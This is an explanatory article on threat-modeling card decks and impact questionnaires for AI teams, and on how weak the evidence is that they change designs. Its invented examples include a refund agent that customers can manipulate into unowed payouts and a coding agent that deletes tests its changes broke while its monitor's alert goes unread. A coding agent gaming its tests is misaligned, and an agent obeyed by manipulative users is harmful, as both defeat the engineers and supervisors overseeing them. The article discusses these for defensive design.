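# Do question-based threat-modeling card decks change how AI teams handle safety risks?

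## What the card decks and questionnaires are and how a session works

Threat modeling means examining a description of a system to find what could go wrong and decide what to do about it. It began in software security, where engineers try to find a design's weaknesses before attackers do, and privacy specialists and AI developers have since adapted it. Teams often work from prepared questions, which come in two main forms. In a card deck, each card names one threat and usually has questions for checking whether that threat applies to the system. An impact assessment is a written questionnaire about a planned system's possible harms and the measures against them. Both now have versions for AI. It is much less clear whether answering the questions changes what engineers build or mostly adds paperwork.

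### Threat modeling and the data flow diagram

Adam Shostack, a security specialist who spent years at Microsoft, organizes threat modeling around four questions, set out in Shostack + Associates' *The Four Question Framework*. A team asks what it is building and what could go wrong, decides how to respond to each problem, and then checks whether it has done the job well enough.

Teams usually answer "what are we working on?" with a data flow diagram, a drawing of a system's processes, data stores, outside parties and the data moving between them. The technique is older than threat modeling; O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems* traces it to the structured analysis methods of the 1970s. Security engineers added the trust boundary, a line (often dashed and red) between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* explains that a call crossing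 this line often needs authentication, and the receiving side may have to treat incoming data as untrusted. Some teams use state machines or message sequence diagrams instead. The choice of drawing matters because the questions that follow are about what it shows, and teams are unlikely to ask about parts of the system it leaves out.

To answer "what can go wrong?", engineers at Microsoft used a list of six kinds of threat, known by the mnemonic STRIDE. A University of Edinburgh class tutorial pairs each threat with the security property it breaks. Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) breaks authentication, tampering breaks integrity, and repudiation (denying that one did something) breaks accountability. Information disclosure breaks confidentiality, and denial of service breaks availability. Elevation of privilege, in which an attacker gains rights they shouldn't have, can break all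 of these properties.

### Elevation of Privilege

A list like STRIDE is most useful to people who already know what tampering looks like in practice. Shostack wanted to draw developers and other people who are not security practitioners into threat modeling (Shostack, 2014, *Elevation of Privilege*), so in 2010 he turned the list into a card game. According to Shostack + Associates' *Elevation of Privilege Game*, he did this after hearing the researcher Laurie Williams describe Protection Poker, a game for estimating security risk.

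The suits are the six STRIDE threats. The original deck had 74 cards, according to *Extension*, a training page from the Norwegian energy company Equinor. The deck now on sale has 88, of which 78 carry threats, according to Agile Stationery's *Elevation of Privilege (EoP) Threat Modeling Card Game*. A typical card states an attack in one sentence. One that Shostack added in 2022 describes an attacker who modifies the team's build system and so produces signed copies of the team's software, according to Shostack + Associates' *Elevation of Privilege*.

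Three to six people play, and they need a diagram of their system first. The rules in *Elevation of Privilege (EoP)*, an online edition, follow the pattern of Spades. One player leads a card, and the others must follow suit if they can. The highest card of that suit takes the trick unless somebody has played from the trump suit, Elevation of Privilege. To play a card, a player reads it aloud and explains how it applies to the system on the whiteboard. A scorekeeper writes down the threat and who found it. A player who holds an ace must come up with an attack that no card clearly covers.

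The scoring determines what players try to produce. Under the rules that Microsoft published, each credible threat earns a point and goes on a list for later analysis. Players need not settle during the game whether the system already has a defense, and a threat with a known defense still counts. Play ends when people get bored or someone else wants the conference room. Players earn no points for fixing a threat. In an appendix on *Elevation of Privilege*, Shostack tells players to write down each threat and address it, but they do the latter after the game, under the team's usual rules for bugs. This scoring is a sensible way to keep beginners talking, but a game can go very well without leading to any change in the software.

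Equinor's *Gamified Threat Modeling* reports that the online game encourages collaboration but takes two hours or more and produces many false positives. Other decks with the same design include OWASP Cornucopia for web applications (2012) and Elevation of MLsec for machine learning (2024).

### LINDDUN GO

Privacy needed a different list because a privacy engineer has to consider both how an outsider might get at the company's data, as a security engineer does, and what the company itself might do with data it holds lawfully and securely. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium published LINDDUN in 2011, modeling it on STRIDE. Its name is also a mnemonic, for seven categories. The definitions below follow *Evaluating the Efficacy of LINDDUN GO for Privacy Threat Modeling* (Langthaler, Eibl and colleagues, 2025), and most of the examples come from Open University's *Privacy Threat Modeling Frameworks*.

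| Category | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linking | Someone connects data items or actions to learn more about a person or group | An advertiser combines scattered data to aim manipulative ads |
| Identifying | Someone learns a person's identity | An analyst re-identifies people in a badly anonymized dataset |
| Non-repudiation | A person cannot deny an action | Police obtain a search for abortion clinics where abortion is illegal |
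| Detecting | Someone infers a person's involvement by observation | A login page greets a registered email address with "welcome back" |
| Data disclosure | A system collects, stores, processes or shares too much personal data | An app tracks location all day without needing to |
| Unawareness and unintervenability | People lack information about, or control over, the use of their data | An app sells data without telling its users |
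| Non-compliance | An organization departs from law, standards or good practice | A company never deletes the data of former users |

Non-repudiation turns a STRIDE entry upside down. A log that proves who did what protects a bank and may endanger a whistleblower.

In the full method, analysts mark which categories could apply to each element of the data flow diagram and work through "threat trees" with about a hundred endpoints. Kim Wuyts, one of the method's developers, conceded in *LINDDUN privacy threat modeling* (Wuyts, 2020) that this demands expertise and involves a good deal of friction. The same year, she and two colleagues introduced a lighter version in *LINDDUN GO* (Wuyts, Sion and Joosen, 2020). They merged related threats, dropped low-priority ones and ended with 35 cards. The edition now on sale has 33.

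A LINDDUN GO card contains more than an Elevation of Privilege card. It gives the threat's title, a summary, the "hotspot" (where in the system the threat can arise), questions that test whether the threat applies, an example, and the consequences for the people concerned. In a session, one person draws a card and checks it against the diagram. If the threat applies, the group documents it. The others then take turns adding threats of the same type until a full round produces nothing new, and the next person draws. Langthaler and colleagues recommend a mixed group that includes developers, system architects, legal experts and data protection officers, and say a session usually takes several hours. Wuyts also described shorter variants, such as one with a time limit and one for a single person.

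Her example of a finished threat record shows what a session produces. A portal's "forgot password" page confirms that it has sent an email, so a stranger can type in anyone's address and learn whether that person has an account. The record lists the diagram element (the portal), the category (detectability), the existing countermeasure (none), the likelihood (limited), the impact (negligible) and an action, which is to show the same message whether or not the account exists. A developer could act on that the same afternoon, but the record has no field for a developer's name or a date.

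In an early trial with students and industry professionals, Wuyts found that users valued the applicability questions and the examples most. They also asked for help with documentation and suggestions for solutions, which the cards lacked.

### PLOT4AI

Isabel Barberá, a privacy engineer based in the Netherlands, applied the idea to AI. She and Wuyts had worked through a machine learning case together, and *No Threat, No Sweat* (Wuyts and Barberá, 2021) lists an impact on design decisions as one of the marks of privacy by design. In 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared, Barberá published PLOT4AI, the Practical Library of Threats for Artificial Intelligence, with 86 threats. *PLOT4AI 2.0* (Barberá, 2025) describes an enlarged edition with 138 threats, including some from generative AI and from agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves.

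According to Agile Stationery's *PLOT4ai*, each printed card in the first edition has a question on one side and recommendations for reducing the threat on the other. Early users of LINDDUN GO had found roughly this kind of advice missing from that deck. The questions are quite specific. The Open University's course gives the example of a team that routinely assumes its users are adults and finds a question in the library about threats to children.

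PLOT4AI's eight categories changed between editions. The original ones included security, safety, accessibility, unawareness, and ethics and human rights, and none had "oversight" in its name. The current ones, listed in the *PLOT4AI* entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, include data governance, cybersecurity, and Accountability & Oversight. The OECD invites users to submit use cases, but the entry shows none.

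If 35 cards take several hours, a 138-card deck would take about four times as long at the same pace, so most teams will have to choose which questions to leave out.

### How a questionnaire differs from a deck

An impact assessment may contain the same question as a card, but one person usually fills it in, often with help from colleagues by email, and then files it or sends it to a reviewer. Nobody has to explain an answer aloud to an engineer who knows more. Unlike a card game, though, an assessment can be mandatory. Some organizations don't let a project proceed until someone has accepted the assessment, and sometimes the law requires one. The best-known legal example is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU and UK law require before high-risk processing of personal data.

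Wuyts told her audience that they needed both a DPIA and threat modeling. She described the DPIA as a legal assessment of who controls the data, for what purpose, and whether a new use is compatible with the old one. Threat modeling is a technical assessment of the architecture. A company can therefore answer every legal question correctly without ever examining the page that reveals who has an account.

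Governments and buyers have written similar forms for AI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability* guidance, part of its AI impact assessment material, has officials consider whether a decision-maker will be able to override or disregard the AI's decisions. Researchers also keep trying to shorten the forms. *Turning Privacy Risk Assessment into 20 Questions for Developers* (2026) presents a tool called PrivacyAkinator, following a study in which 12 novice developers struggled with the privacy worksheets of the US standards agency NIST.

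Card decks and questionnaires also overlap. A person who plays LINDDUN GO alone is more or less filling in a questionnaire. A card on automated decision-making from the consultancy Thoughtworks suggests next steps that include enabling human oversight for high-risk decisions, conducting a data protection impact assessment and forming an ethics committee. Human oversight changes the product if someone builds it, but the assessment is another questionnaire and the committee is another group of people to answer questions.

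### A refund agent, from question to change

In an invented example, an online shop plans to add a customer-service agent, which is a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds without a clerk. In a data flow diagram, the customer is an outside party whose messages go through a chat window to the agent, which is a process. The agent reads two data stores, the order database and the refund policy. A second process, the refund tool, passes the agent's refund requests to a payment company, another outside party. Every action goes into a log, and a support supervisor reads a summary of the log each morning. One trust boundary runs between the customer and the chat window, because anyone can type anything there, and another between the shop and the payment company.

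The diagram shows data flowing from the log to the supervisor, with no arrow running back. She can learn on Tuesday that the agent paid out far too much on Monday, but she has no way to stop it.

A question about oversight ought to bring this out. A suitable one comes from HECVAT, a questionnaire that American universities send to software suppliers. HECVAT Pro's *Human Oversight for AI Actions*, a plain-English guide, explains the item as a question about whether a human must review and approve an AI system's actions before the system executes them, particularly actions that affect data, money or business operations. For the question to do any good, six things have to happen:

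1. Someone asks the question.
2. Someone recognizes a threat.
3. Someone records it.
4. Someone decides on a response and owns it.
5. Engineers change the system.
6. Harm falls.

The process can stop at any step. The team may never reach the question because the hour runs out or because whoever picked the cards chose only security cards.

If the question does come up, the project lead may reply that yes, the supervisor reviews refunds every day. That is true, but the question is about approval before the money moves, and the supervisor sees refunds only afterward. The "yes" would probably stand on a form, but in a group discussion a developer looking at the diagram might point out the missing arrow. The team would then have identified a threat: a customer can talk the agent into refunds that the shop does not owe, and nobody can stop the payments until the next day. This works only if the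 diagram is detailed enough. When Langthaler and colleagues applied LINDDUN GO to a plan for charging electric cars, they could not assess detectability at all because the design-stage diagram lacked the details needed to answer the questions.

If the team recognizes the threat, a record modeled on Wuyts's example would list the refund tool as the element, the persuasive customer as the threat, and a hold on large refunds as the action. A note that reads "oversight: needs improvement" would be hard to understand three weeks later.

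Somebody then has to decide what to do about the risk. LINDDUN's options are to accept it, mitigate it or transfer it to another party. Accepting it can be reasonable. If the typical refund is $30 and the agent will serve a hundred customers in its first month, the shop might launch and look again later. An unchanged design therefore doesn't prove that the question was wasted. It is a worse sign if nobody made a decision. Elevation of Privilege has no phase for these decisions, but Barking Iguana's *Threat Modelling*, a workshop guide from a practitioner's site, reserves the last 15 minutes of the session for them. The group names an owner for each top mitigation, decides which work goes into that week's backlog, and writes down any risk it has accepted.

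If the owner chooses mitigation, she could have the refund tool hold every payment above $200 until the supervisor approves it, and give the supervisor a switch that halts all refunds. That would add the missing arrow. She could instead add a line to the agent's instructions to be careful with large refunds. This is a real but weak change, because a customer may be able to get the agent to ignore an instruction, but not to bypass a limit written in the payment tool's code. Or she could write in the operations manual that supervisors monitor refunds. She could mark the threat as closed after any of these three changes.

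Even the strongest of these may not reduce the loss. A customer who wants $900 can get it in five refunds of $180, each below the limit. Or a supervisor who receives 300 requests a day may find that the first few hundred are fine and start approving the rest unread. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, addresses this second problem in a checklist on human intervention (EDPS, 2026). One item covers whether an organization has defined metrics for oversight, such as how often reviewers override the system and what share of errors they detect. Overrides are easy to count, but the count is hard to interpret because a supervisor who rejects nothing may be overseeing an excellent agent or may have stopped looking. The shop can use the detection rate to distinguish these cases if it has some other way of knowing which refunds were wrong.

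### Oversight failure

The supervisor who approves requests without reading them is an example of oversight failure, in which the people or mechanisms that should notice, stop or correct an AI system fail to do so. The agent's mistaken refund is an ordinary error, and oversight failed when the supervisor did not catch it.

Two more invented cases show how varied such failures are. In the first, a hospital uses software to rank patients for urgent scans, and a doctor may change the order. Her screen shows the ranks without the reasons and she has 40 seconds per patient, so she leaves a wrong rank unchanged. In the second, a coding agent starts deleting tests that its changes have broken. A monitoring program detects this but alerts an engineer who no longer works at the company.

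Both organizations could truthfully answer on a form that they have oversight. EDPS (2025) warned that adding a human to a decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes and is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful ones. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) similarly argues that users can oversee agents only if the builders deliberately design mechanisms that let them act. A card in another deck, Journalism AI Library's *Human-in-the-loop*, describes the hospital's problem: "Oversight only works if the reviewer has time and reason to look closely." So a question about oversight needs to cover the reviewer's time, authority and information, because a question that anyone can answer with "yes, a human reviews it" will miss most of the failures that matter.

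### Two views of what the questions do

People who favor these tools think teams miss threats mainly because nobody in the room thinks of them. Developers know their own system well but seldom know the range of ways such systems go wrong. The cards give them that knowledge while the design is still a drawing and easy to change. Supporters also value the conversation, because the person who knows that an arrow is missing from the diagram may not be the person who would have filled in the form. They think the session can even replace paperwork. Abigail Dubiniecki, writing in a privacy law journal in 2020, thought LINDDUN GO particularly suited to fast-moving software teams that have no time to read extensive documentation.

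Skeptics think engineers often know perfectly well what is wrong but lack the time, authority or incentive to fix it. In their view, a question provides none of these, and a written answer can take the place of a repair because it satisfies whoever asked for it. Some features of the tools support this view. Elevation of Privilege awards points for naming threats. Wuyts counted traceability and accountability under data protection law among the benefits of LINDDUN's records, and a company gets those benefits whether or not the design changes. Software can even produce the record without the team. *PILLAR* (2024) describes a system in which several language models, each prompted to play a specialist's role, go through LINDDUN GO cards together. The resulting list may be good, but it won't help developers notice threats if nobody reads it.

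Each side can accept some of what the other believes. A document can be useful later, for example when a new manager finds that her predecessor accepted a risk because the shop had only a hundred customers, and it now has a million. Prompts are also likely to be of some use to people who have never encountered the threat. The two sides disagree about whether ignorance or a lack of time and authority is the more common obstacle in practice. In the refund example, the card's defenders are right if nobody had thought of the $200 hold until the question came up, and the skeptics are right if two engineers had proposed it in March and were overruled because of the launch date.

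A team that had already planned the hold would record the same threat and make the same fix as a team that first thought of the hold during the session. Counting threats therefore can't show whether the questions changed what the team did, and counting fixes can show it only if there is some way to know what the team would have built without the questions.

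## What research reviews say has and has not been measured

To find out what a team would have built without the questions, researchers need to compare similar teams that do and don't use them. Reviews of research on AI tools and privacy assessments show that such comparisons are rare. Most evaluators have asked people whether a tool was clear and easy to use, or described a project that used it.

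### Usability and effectiveness

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, reviewed tools that help people deal with ethical problems while building or deploying AI. These range from checklists and workshop guides to software that tests a model for bias. Their search in late 2022 found 243 candidates. They removed those that were unavailable, too abstract or otherwise unsuitable, which left 145. They then picked 27 for variety and read 37 publications that discussed evaluations of those 27.

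Most of the evaluations were small, qualitative studies of usability, which is how easily people can use a tool as its makers intended. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, which is how far using a tool causes the intended outcome. Two studied the "initial effectiveness" of a workshop guide, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. Of the other two, one only attributed its guide's impact on society to the guide's effectiveness, and the other only remarked that user-focused measures capture just part of what makes a project succeed. Berman and colleagues chose the tools for variety, so these numbers are not an estimate for the whole field. Companies may also have evaluations that they never published.

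A tool can be effective but score badly on usability, particularly if it is meant to disrupt people's habits. Suppose the shop with the refund agent tries two tools. The first is a form with the question "Does a human oversee the agent?" The project lead ticks "yes", finishes in four minutes and gives the form top marks. The second is a card with a question about how the supervisor would stop a payment the agent has already requested. The lead can't answer it. Two developers redraw the diagram, the launch slips by a week, and the lead rates the card as badly suited to a busy team. Someone relying on a usability study would choose the form, even though the card led the shop to put a hold on large refunds.

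A tool can be both irritating and useless, and teams won't use a deck that everyone dislikes, so its makers do need usability tests. But those tests aren't enough on their own. Berman and colleagues found that evaluators often required a tool to fit existing work, so that people could learn it quickly and use it without changing their workflow much. If a team's workflow is the reason that nobody thinks about oversight, a tool that leaves the workflow alone may not help.

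One of the publications compared an automated tool with an interactive one and noted that automation saves time but may leave users understanding less because they explore less. The same could be true of software that goes through the LINDDUN GO cards for a team.

This evidence is also hard to apply to card decks because people usually play them in groups, while most evaluators watched one person at a time. In one study, the researchers gave each participant an analysis supposedly done by a teammate and told them to act as the team's decision-maker. A real developer who finds a problem often has to persuade a manager to spend time on it. The study left out that step, where skeptics expect most findings to be dropped.

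### Newer counts of AI tools

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a much looser standard in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*. They checked whether the publications introducing 226 tools reported any test of usability or effectiveness, and only 82 (36%) did. They counted pilots and experiments, but also hypothetical case studies, in which the makers illustrate how somebody might use the tool, so a card deck could qualify without any team having used it.

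The reviewers may have missed tests that outsiders ran later, because they relied on what the tools' makers had reported. Their count also can't show whether the field has improved since Berman and colleagues' search, because the two groups chose tools differently and counted different things.

Of the 82 tools with some validation, 78% addressed developers and only 18% addressed organizational leaders. This matters to the dispute over whether teams lack knowledge or authority. If the main obstacle is that developers can't get time or permission to fix the problems they find, most of these tools are aimed at people who can't remove it.

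In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools, Mark Frameworks*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) counted 938 tools in the OECD's catalogue, which includes PLOT4AI, in July 2025. They analyzed the tools' objectives and the claimed benefits of 24 certification schemes. They did not measure whether anyone received those benefits.

Researchers have made more progress on measuring AI systems themselves. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) collects measures that 257 papers proposed for assessing whether a system follows ethical principles such as fairness. Some of these could serve as outcomes in a study of a card deck, although a model's bias score alone can't show whether the deck affected it.

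### Privacy assessments and threat modeling

Privacy researchers have had longer to collect evidence. Organizations began using privacy impact assessments widely in the 1990s, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) later introduced the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviews 45 studies of how these assessments work in practice, drawn from a search of four databases in November 2023. It excludes purely theoretical papers.

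Thirty of these were primary research, and only four were quantitative, all of them surveys. A survey can show what people think an assessment achieved, but the respondents don't know what their system would have looked like without it. Most used convenience samples, meaning whoever the researchers could easily reach, and none gave confidence intervals to show how uncertain their percentages were. The best sample came from a survey of the EU's data protection authorities, which 17 of 27 answered, but it mostly collected regulators' opinions in free text. Most of the qualitative studies did not explain how the researchers analyzed their data.

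Iwaya and colleagues describe the results as contradictory. Some studies report that assessments helped developers find risks and choose protections while the design could still change. Others report that people carried out assessments for show or after the important decisions, then didn't use them. Researchers also disagree about whether assessments should be mandatory and whether an assessor can be independent of the organization that pays for the work.

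These contradictions are milder than they sound, because nobody measured an effect that a second study could contradict. Most of the studies are also mixed. Iwaya and colleagues found positive points in 43 of the 45 and negative points in 39, so at least 37 contained both. An assessment might well change a design at one company and be ignored at another, but there is no good estimate of how often each happens.

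The benefits reported most often were legal compliance and communication with regulators, while protecting people from privacy harms came up less often. This fits the skeptics' view that organizations value the document, although a benefit may appear in many papers because it is easy to observe. Some practitioners also reported trouble after the assessment because their organization had no way to follow up on the measures it had promised.

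Other reviews reached similar conclusions. In *On the Evaluation of Privacy Impact Assessment and Privacy Risk Assessment Methodologies*, Wairimu, Iwaya and colleagues (2024) reviewed published methods and found that researchers rarely evaluate how well they perform in practice. When researchers do, they mostly use case studies.

Borovits, Tamburri and Van Den Heuvel (2026), in *Privacy Engineering*, reviewed 90 studies published between 2018 and early 2025, with a search that favored studies with some evidence of implementation, evaluation or day-to-day operation. Even so, they found that work on governance describes roles and processes more often than it tests whether a policy leads to working controls in the software. They also cite an analysis of mobile apps that found widespread mismatches between privacy policies and code, which is a good reason for a study to check the software as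 well as the completed form. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), an October study of privacy professionals, still describes the evidence as contradictory, with too few observations since the GDPR.

Research on threat modeling has a similar gap. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) notes that few evaluations take place in industry, and then describes one. The researchers applied three methods to a case from a small company and checked how many of the relevant threats on a standard list for language models each method covered. They then asked the company's team how suitable the methods seemed and whether it could act on the results. A real case is more informative than an imaginary one, but asking a team whether it could act on the results doesn't show whether it did.

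### What a decisive study would need

In a better study, researchers could give every team the same unfinished system with five planted faults, such as a refund tool with no limit or an alarm that goes to a former employee. They would randomly assign teams to work with or without a card deck. Someone who doesn't know which teams had the deck would then inspect each finished system and count the faults fixed.

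*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) uses a related method to compare two threat modeling tools. The researchers ran the tools on two applications with known vulnerabilities and checked which threats the tools covered. A study of card decks would also have to check what the teams repaired.

The comparison teams should spend as long discussing the system as the teams with cards. Otherwise the study may credit the deck with improvements that two hours of discussion would have produced without it. All the teams also need a deadline and other work to finish. Without these, lack of time can't stop a team from fixing a fault, and the deck will look more effective than it would in an ordinary company.

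A trial would need enough teams to distinguish the deck's effect from chance. Suppose that teams without the deck fix 30% of the planted faults and teams with it fix 50%. With only 20 faults in each group (or "arm") of the trial, the expected result is six fixes without the deck and ten with it, but chance could easily produce eight in each. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is about 15 percentage points here, so a deck that truly adds 20 points could easily appear to add 5 or 35.

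Researchers choose a significance level and a level of power before the trial. With a 5% significance level, they count a result only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so that if the deck does nothing, only one trial in 20 will produce a false positive. With 80% power, four trials in five will detect the effect if the deck adds 20 points. This requires the true effect to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond the cutoff, because trials would miss an effect exactly at the cutoff half the time. The 20 points must therefore equal about 2.8 standard errors, so the standard error can be at most about 7.1 points.

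The remaining step is to find how many faults make the standard error that small. Statisticians measure the unpredictability of a yes-or-no outcome by multiplying the chance of "yes" by the chance of "no". That gives 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 without the deck and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with it, or 0.46 together. The number of faults needed in each arm is then:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.46 ÷ 0.20² ≈ 90.2, which rounds up to 91.

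This assumes that the faults are independent, so a team that fixes one is no more or less likely to fix another. In practice, a team with an experienced security engineer may fix all five, and a team in a hurry may fix none. Statisticians measure this similarity with a within-team correlation, which is 0 if faults in the same team are no more alike than faults in different teams and 1 if each team fixes either everything or nothing. If the correlation is 0.2 and each team has five faults, the required number of faults grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2 = 1.8. The trial then needs about 164 faults per arm, which means 33 teams per arm, or 66 in all.

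Planting more faults is a poor substitute for recruiting more teams. With ten faults per team, the trial would still need about 26 teams per arm. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more teams, about 128 per arm if the deck raises the share of fixed faults only from 30% to 40%. A trial with five teams per arm would have roughly a one-in-five chance of detecting even the 20-point improvement, so finding no effect would be very weak evidence against the deck.

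Sixty-six teams are hard to recruit, which helps explain why researchers have more often experimented on individual developers. Several companies could each supply some of the teams, with random assignment within each company so that differences between companies don't distort the result. The researchers should also avoid relying on volunteers. Berman and colleagues warn that people already enthusiastic about responsible AI can make a tool look more effective than it would be for its intended users.

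They also recommend that evaluators write down a theory of change, the chain of causes by which a tool is supposed to work, and test each link if they can. For a card deck, the links are the six steps from question to change. If teams with the deck recognized 80% of the faults and teams without it recognized 40%, but both fixed about 30%, then the cards taught people something, but an obstacle later in the chain limited repairs. If both recognition and repairs rose, ignorance had been a large part of the problem. Even then, the trial would measure only as far as the fifth step, a changed system. To learn whether harm also fell, researchers would have to follow real systems after launch.

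## Tests of how many real threats people find with cards and threat lists

Several groups of researchers have tested how well people recognize threats when using a card deck or threat list. They usually report precision, the share of listed threats that are real, and recall, the share of real threats that are listed. If a system has 20 real threats and a team lists 15 threats, 9 of them real, the team's precision is 9/15, or 60%, and its recall is 9/20, or 45%.

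A team can easily raise precision at the expense of recall, or recall at the expense of precision. If it lists only the threat it is surest of, its precision will probably be 100% and its recall 5%. If it copies out every card in the deck, it will miss little that the deck covers, but much of the list will be wrong. For most safety purposes recall matters more, because an engineer can check a false threat and cross it out but can't check a real threat that was never listed. Precision still matters, because a developer who has checked many false threats may not bother to check the rest.

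Nobody knows all the real threats in a system, so researchers calculate recall against an answer key they write. What they include in it affects the results a lot.

### Student teams using STRIDE

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, gives the most detailed figures for STRIDE. In the main part of the study, 41 master's students in computer science formed ten teams and analyzed the design of an online newspaper system. They used a catalog of 12 "threat trees", which break the STRIDE categories down into specific attacks, rather than the Elevation of Privilege cards. They started in a four-hour lab session and finished at home over about ten days. They had attended three lectures, which was more training than most practitioners at Microsoft had, since those practitioners had at most two hours.

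Two of the researchers marked the reports. The average team listed 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Average precision was 81% and average recall was 36%. Finding each correct threat took about 33 minutes of one person's time, or more than an hour including the write-up.

Teams varied widely around these averages. The best team found 53 of the 55 threats that applied to its part of the system, while the worst found 8 of 60. Eight of the ten teams found fewer than 40%, and the median team found about a quarter. Teams that spent longer did not find noticeably more.

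The low recall is more striking because the students had a written prompt for every threat they missed. Scandariato and colleagues counted a threat as missed if it was in the catalog, applied to the system, and appeared nowhere in the team's report. The teams also needed only one example of each type of threat. If they had listed every threat to every element of their diagrams, the average list would have had 214 entries.

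The researchers looked for particular threats that the teams kept forgetting and didn't find any. They suspected that the number of entries had overwhelmed the students. In the denial-of-service category, which had as many as 20 entries, the teams missed almost three times as many threats as they found. Very long decks such as PLOT4AI, which has 138 threats, may have the same problem. Adding a card gives a team one more threat it could recognize, but leaves less time and attention for the others.

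The students mostly didn't realize how much they had missed. They rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty, and the teams that rated threat finding as harder tended to find more correct threats. A real team could finish a session believing it had been thorough when it had missed most of the threats, and a manager reading the completed record would be just as reassured.

In a third year, 16 more students in four teams analyzed a version of the system that had login and access controls. Precision fell slightly to 76% and recall to 31%. These teams also wrote security requirements before and after using STRIDE, which provides rare evidence about results other than the list of threats. At first they assumed that the system would verify its users somehow, and none of their access rules covered deleting data. Afterward they asked for time limits on login sessions, passwords that are hard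 to guess, and ways for the system to prove its identity to customers. They also added backup measures in case the access rules failed.

A developer could implement most of those requirements, so the analysis may have affected what these students would have built. But there were only four teams, and they were looking at the system for a second time, so some of the improvement might have come from a few more days of thought rather than from STRIDE.

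### Disagreement between teams

If one team finds 53 threats and another finds 8, a company's results will depend heavily on who is on the team. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes a larger comparison by the Software Engineering Institute, a research center at Carnegie Mellon University. More than 250 people took part, from novices to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to one of two systems, an aircraft maintenance app or a drone, then learned a second method and applied it to the other system.

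The researchers compared STRIDE with two methods that rely more on imagination. Security Cards is a brainstorming deck from the University of Washington whose cards cover the people an attack could hurt and attackers' motives, resources and methods. In Persona non Grata, a team invents a specific attacker and works out what that person would do. Mead's example is Mike, a former contractor who is turned down for a job with a town and uses stolen radio equipment to release sewage into its parks. Mike is based on a man who did much the same in Queensland, Australia, in 2000.

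Together, the 23 teams with Security Cards reported the widest range of threat types, but individual teams often missed threats that others reported. The 13 STRIDE teams also varied greatly. The 17 Persona non Grata teams covered a narrower range and agreed with each other more. None of the three methods led teams to report most of the valid threats.

The study compared the threats teams reported with a set of threat types that professionals had identified. With some methods, teams reported many threats outside this set, which Mead notes may be false positives or just unusual. This comparison is a problem for a deck meant to encourage creativity, because a team that thinks of a threat the professionals overlooked will appear to have made a mistake.

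When teams disagree this much, a second team should help. Suppose each team has a 36% chance of noticing a given threat, as in the STRIDE study, and that teams miss threats independently. Two teams would then both miss it about 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64), so at least one would notice it 59% of the time. With three teams this rises to 74%. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because misses aren't independent. Mead reports that teams using some of the methods never found certain types of threat. For those types, a company would gain more by switching methods than by using the same deck again.

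Recall also counts every threat equally. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, in *Finding security threats that matter*, compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a variant that puts risk first, in two industrial case studies. People found the same number of threats in the same time with either method, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. In the refund example, a team that noticed only that the supervisor couldn't stop a payment would have done better, despite its lower recall, than a team that noticed five minor ways to learn what a customer had ordered.

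### LINDDUN on paper and in cards

*Empirical evaluation of a privacy-focused threat modeling methodology* (Wuyts, Scandariato and Joosen, 2014) reports three studies testing the full LINDDUN method and describes the results as encouraging overall. According to a summary by Langthaler and colleagues, the threats that people listed were satisfactorily correct, but their lists needed to be more complete, which resembles the STRIDE result. *Privacy Threats in Software Architectures* (Wuyts, 2015) explains that the method's developers later updated and extended the threat trees. This should help if people had missed threats that the old trees left out, but it could make things worse if they were already struggling to get through the trees.

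LINDDUN GO has far fewer entries to work through. Langthaler and colleagues tried it on their car-charging plan with a three-person analysis team. None of the three had used LINDDUN or STRIDE before, but between them they knew about systems engineering, energy and privacy technology. They prepared by reading the game's instructions and category definitions, as a busy company team might.

The plan was for an Austrian energy community, an association whose members trade electricity with each other. A forecast of when the community will have cheap power can help a charging station save money. In one version of the plan, the community makes this forecast itself. In the other, it sends every household's detailed meter readings, along with the meters' identifiers, to an outside forecasting company. Detailed readings can reveal a household's habits, and the forecast should work just as well with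 combined readings from many households. The researchers deliberately included this flaw to see whether the cards would help people find it.

The cards helped the team find the flaw by directing its attention to the right data flow, but they were only part of the reason. The same linking and identifying cards applied to both versions of the plan. The team considered those threats a problem only in the version with the outside company, because it had already drawn a trust boundary there and decided that outsiders shouldn't have such data. The researchers also knew about the flaw in advance, so the exercise can't show how often a team without that knowledge would catch it.

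The team missed a flaw that one card describes, which is sharing personal data with more services or outside parties than necessary. The team decided that the card didn't apply because the forecasting company needed the data to make the forecast. But the researchers had chosen this scenario precisely because combined readings would be enough for the forecast. They later noted that combining the readings would help with this threat too, although they hadn't counted it as one. Other cards had already led them to the same fix.

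The threats that nobody had planned are better evidence for the deck. The plan had no process for deleting old data, too little information for households about how the community would use their readings, and no proper way for households to correct or erase their stored data. Langthaler and colleagues attribute some of these oversights to their own technical outlook. The cards therefore supplied something the designers lacked, and the result also supports the team's advice to include people from outside engineering.

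The examples on the cards also helped with precision. One card's general description might have led the team to record a threat that wasn't there, but the examples showed that the card was about something else.

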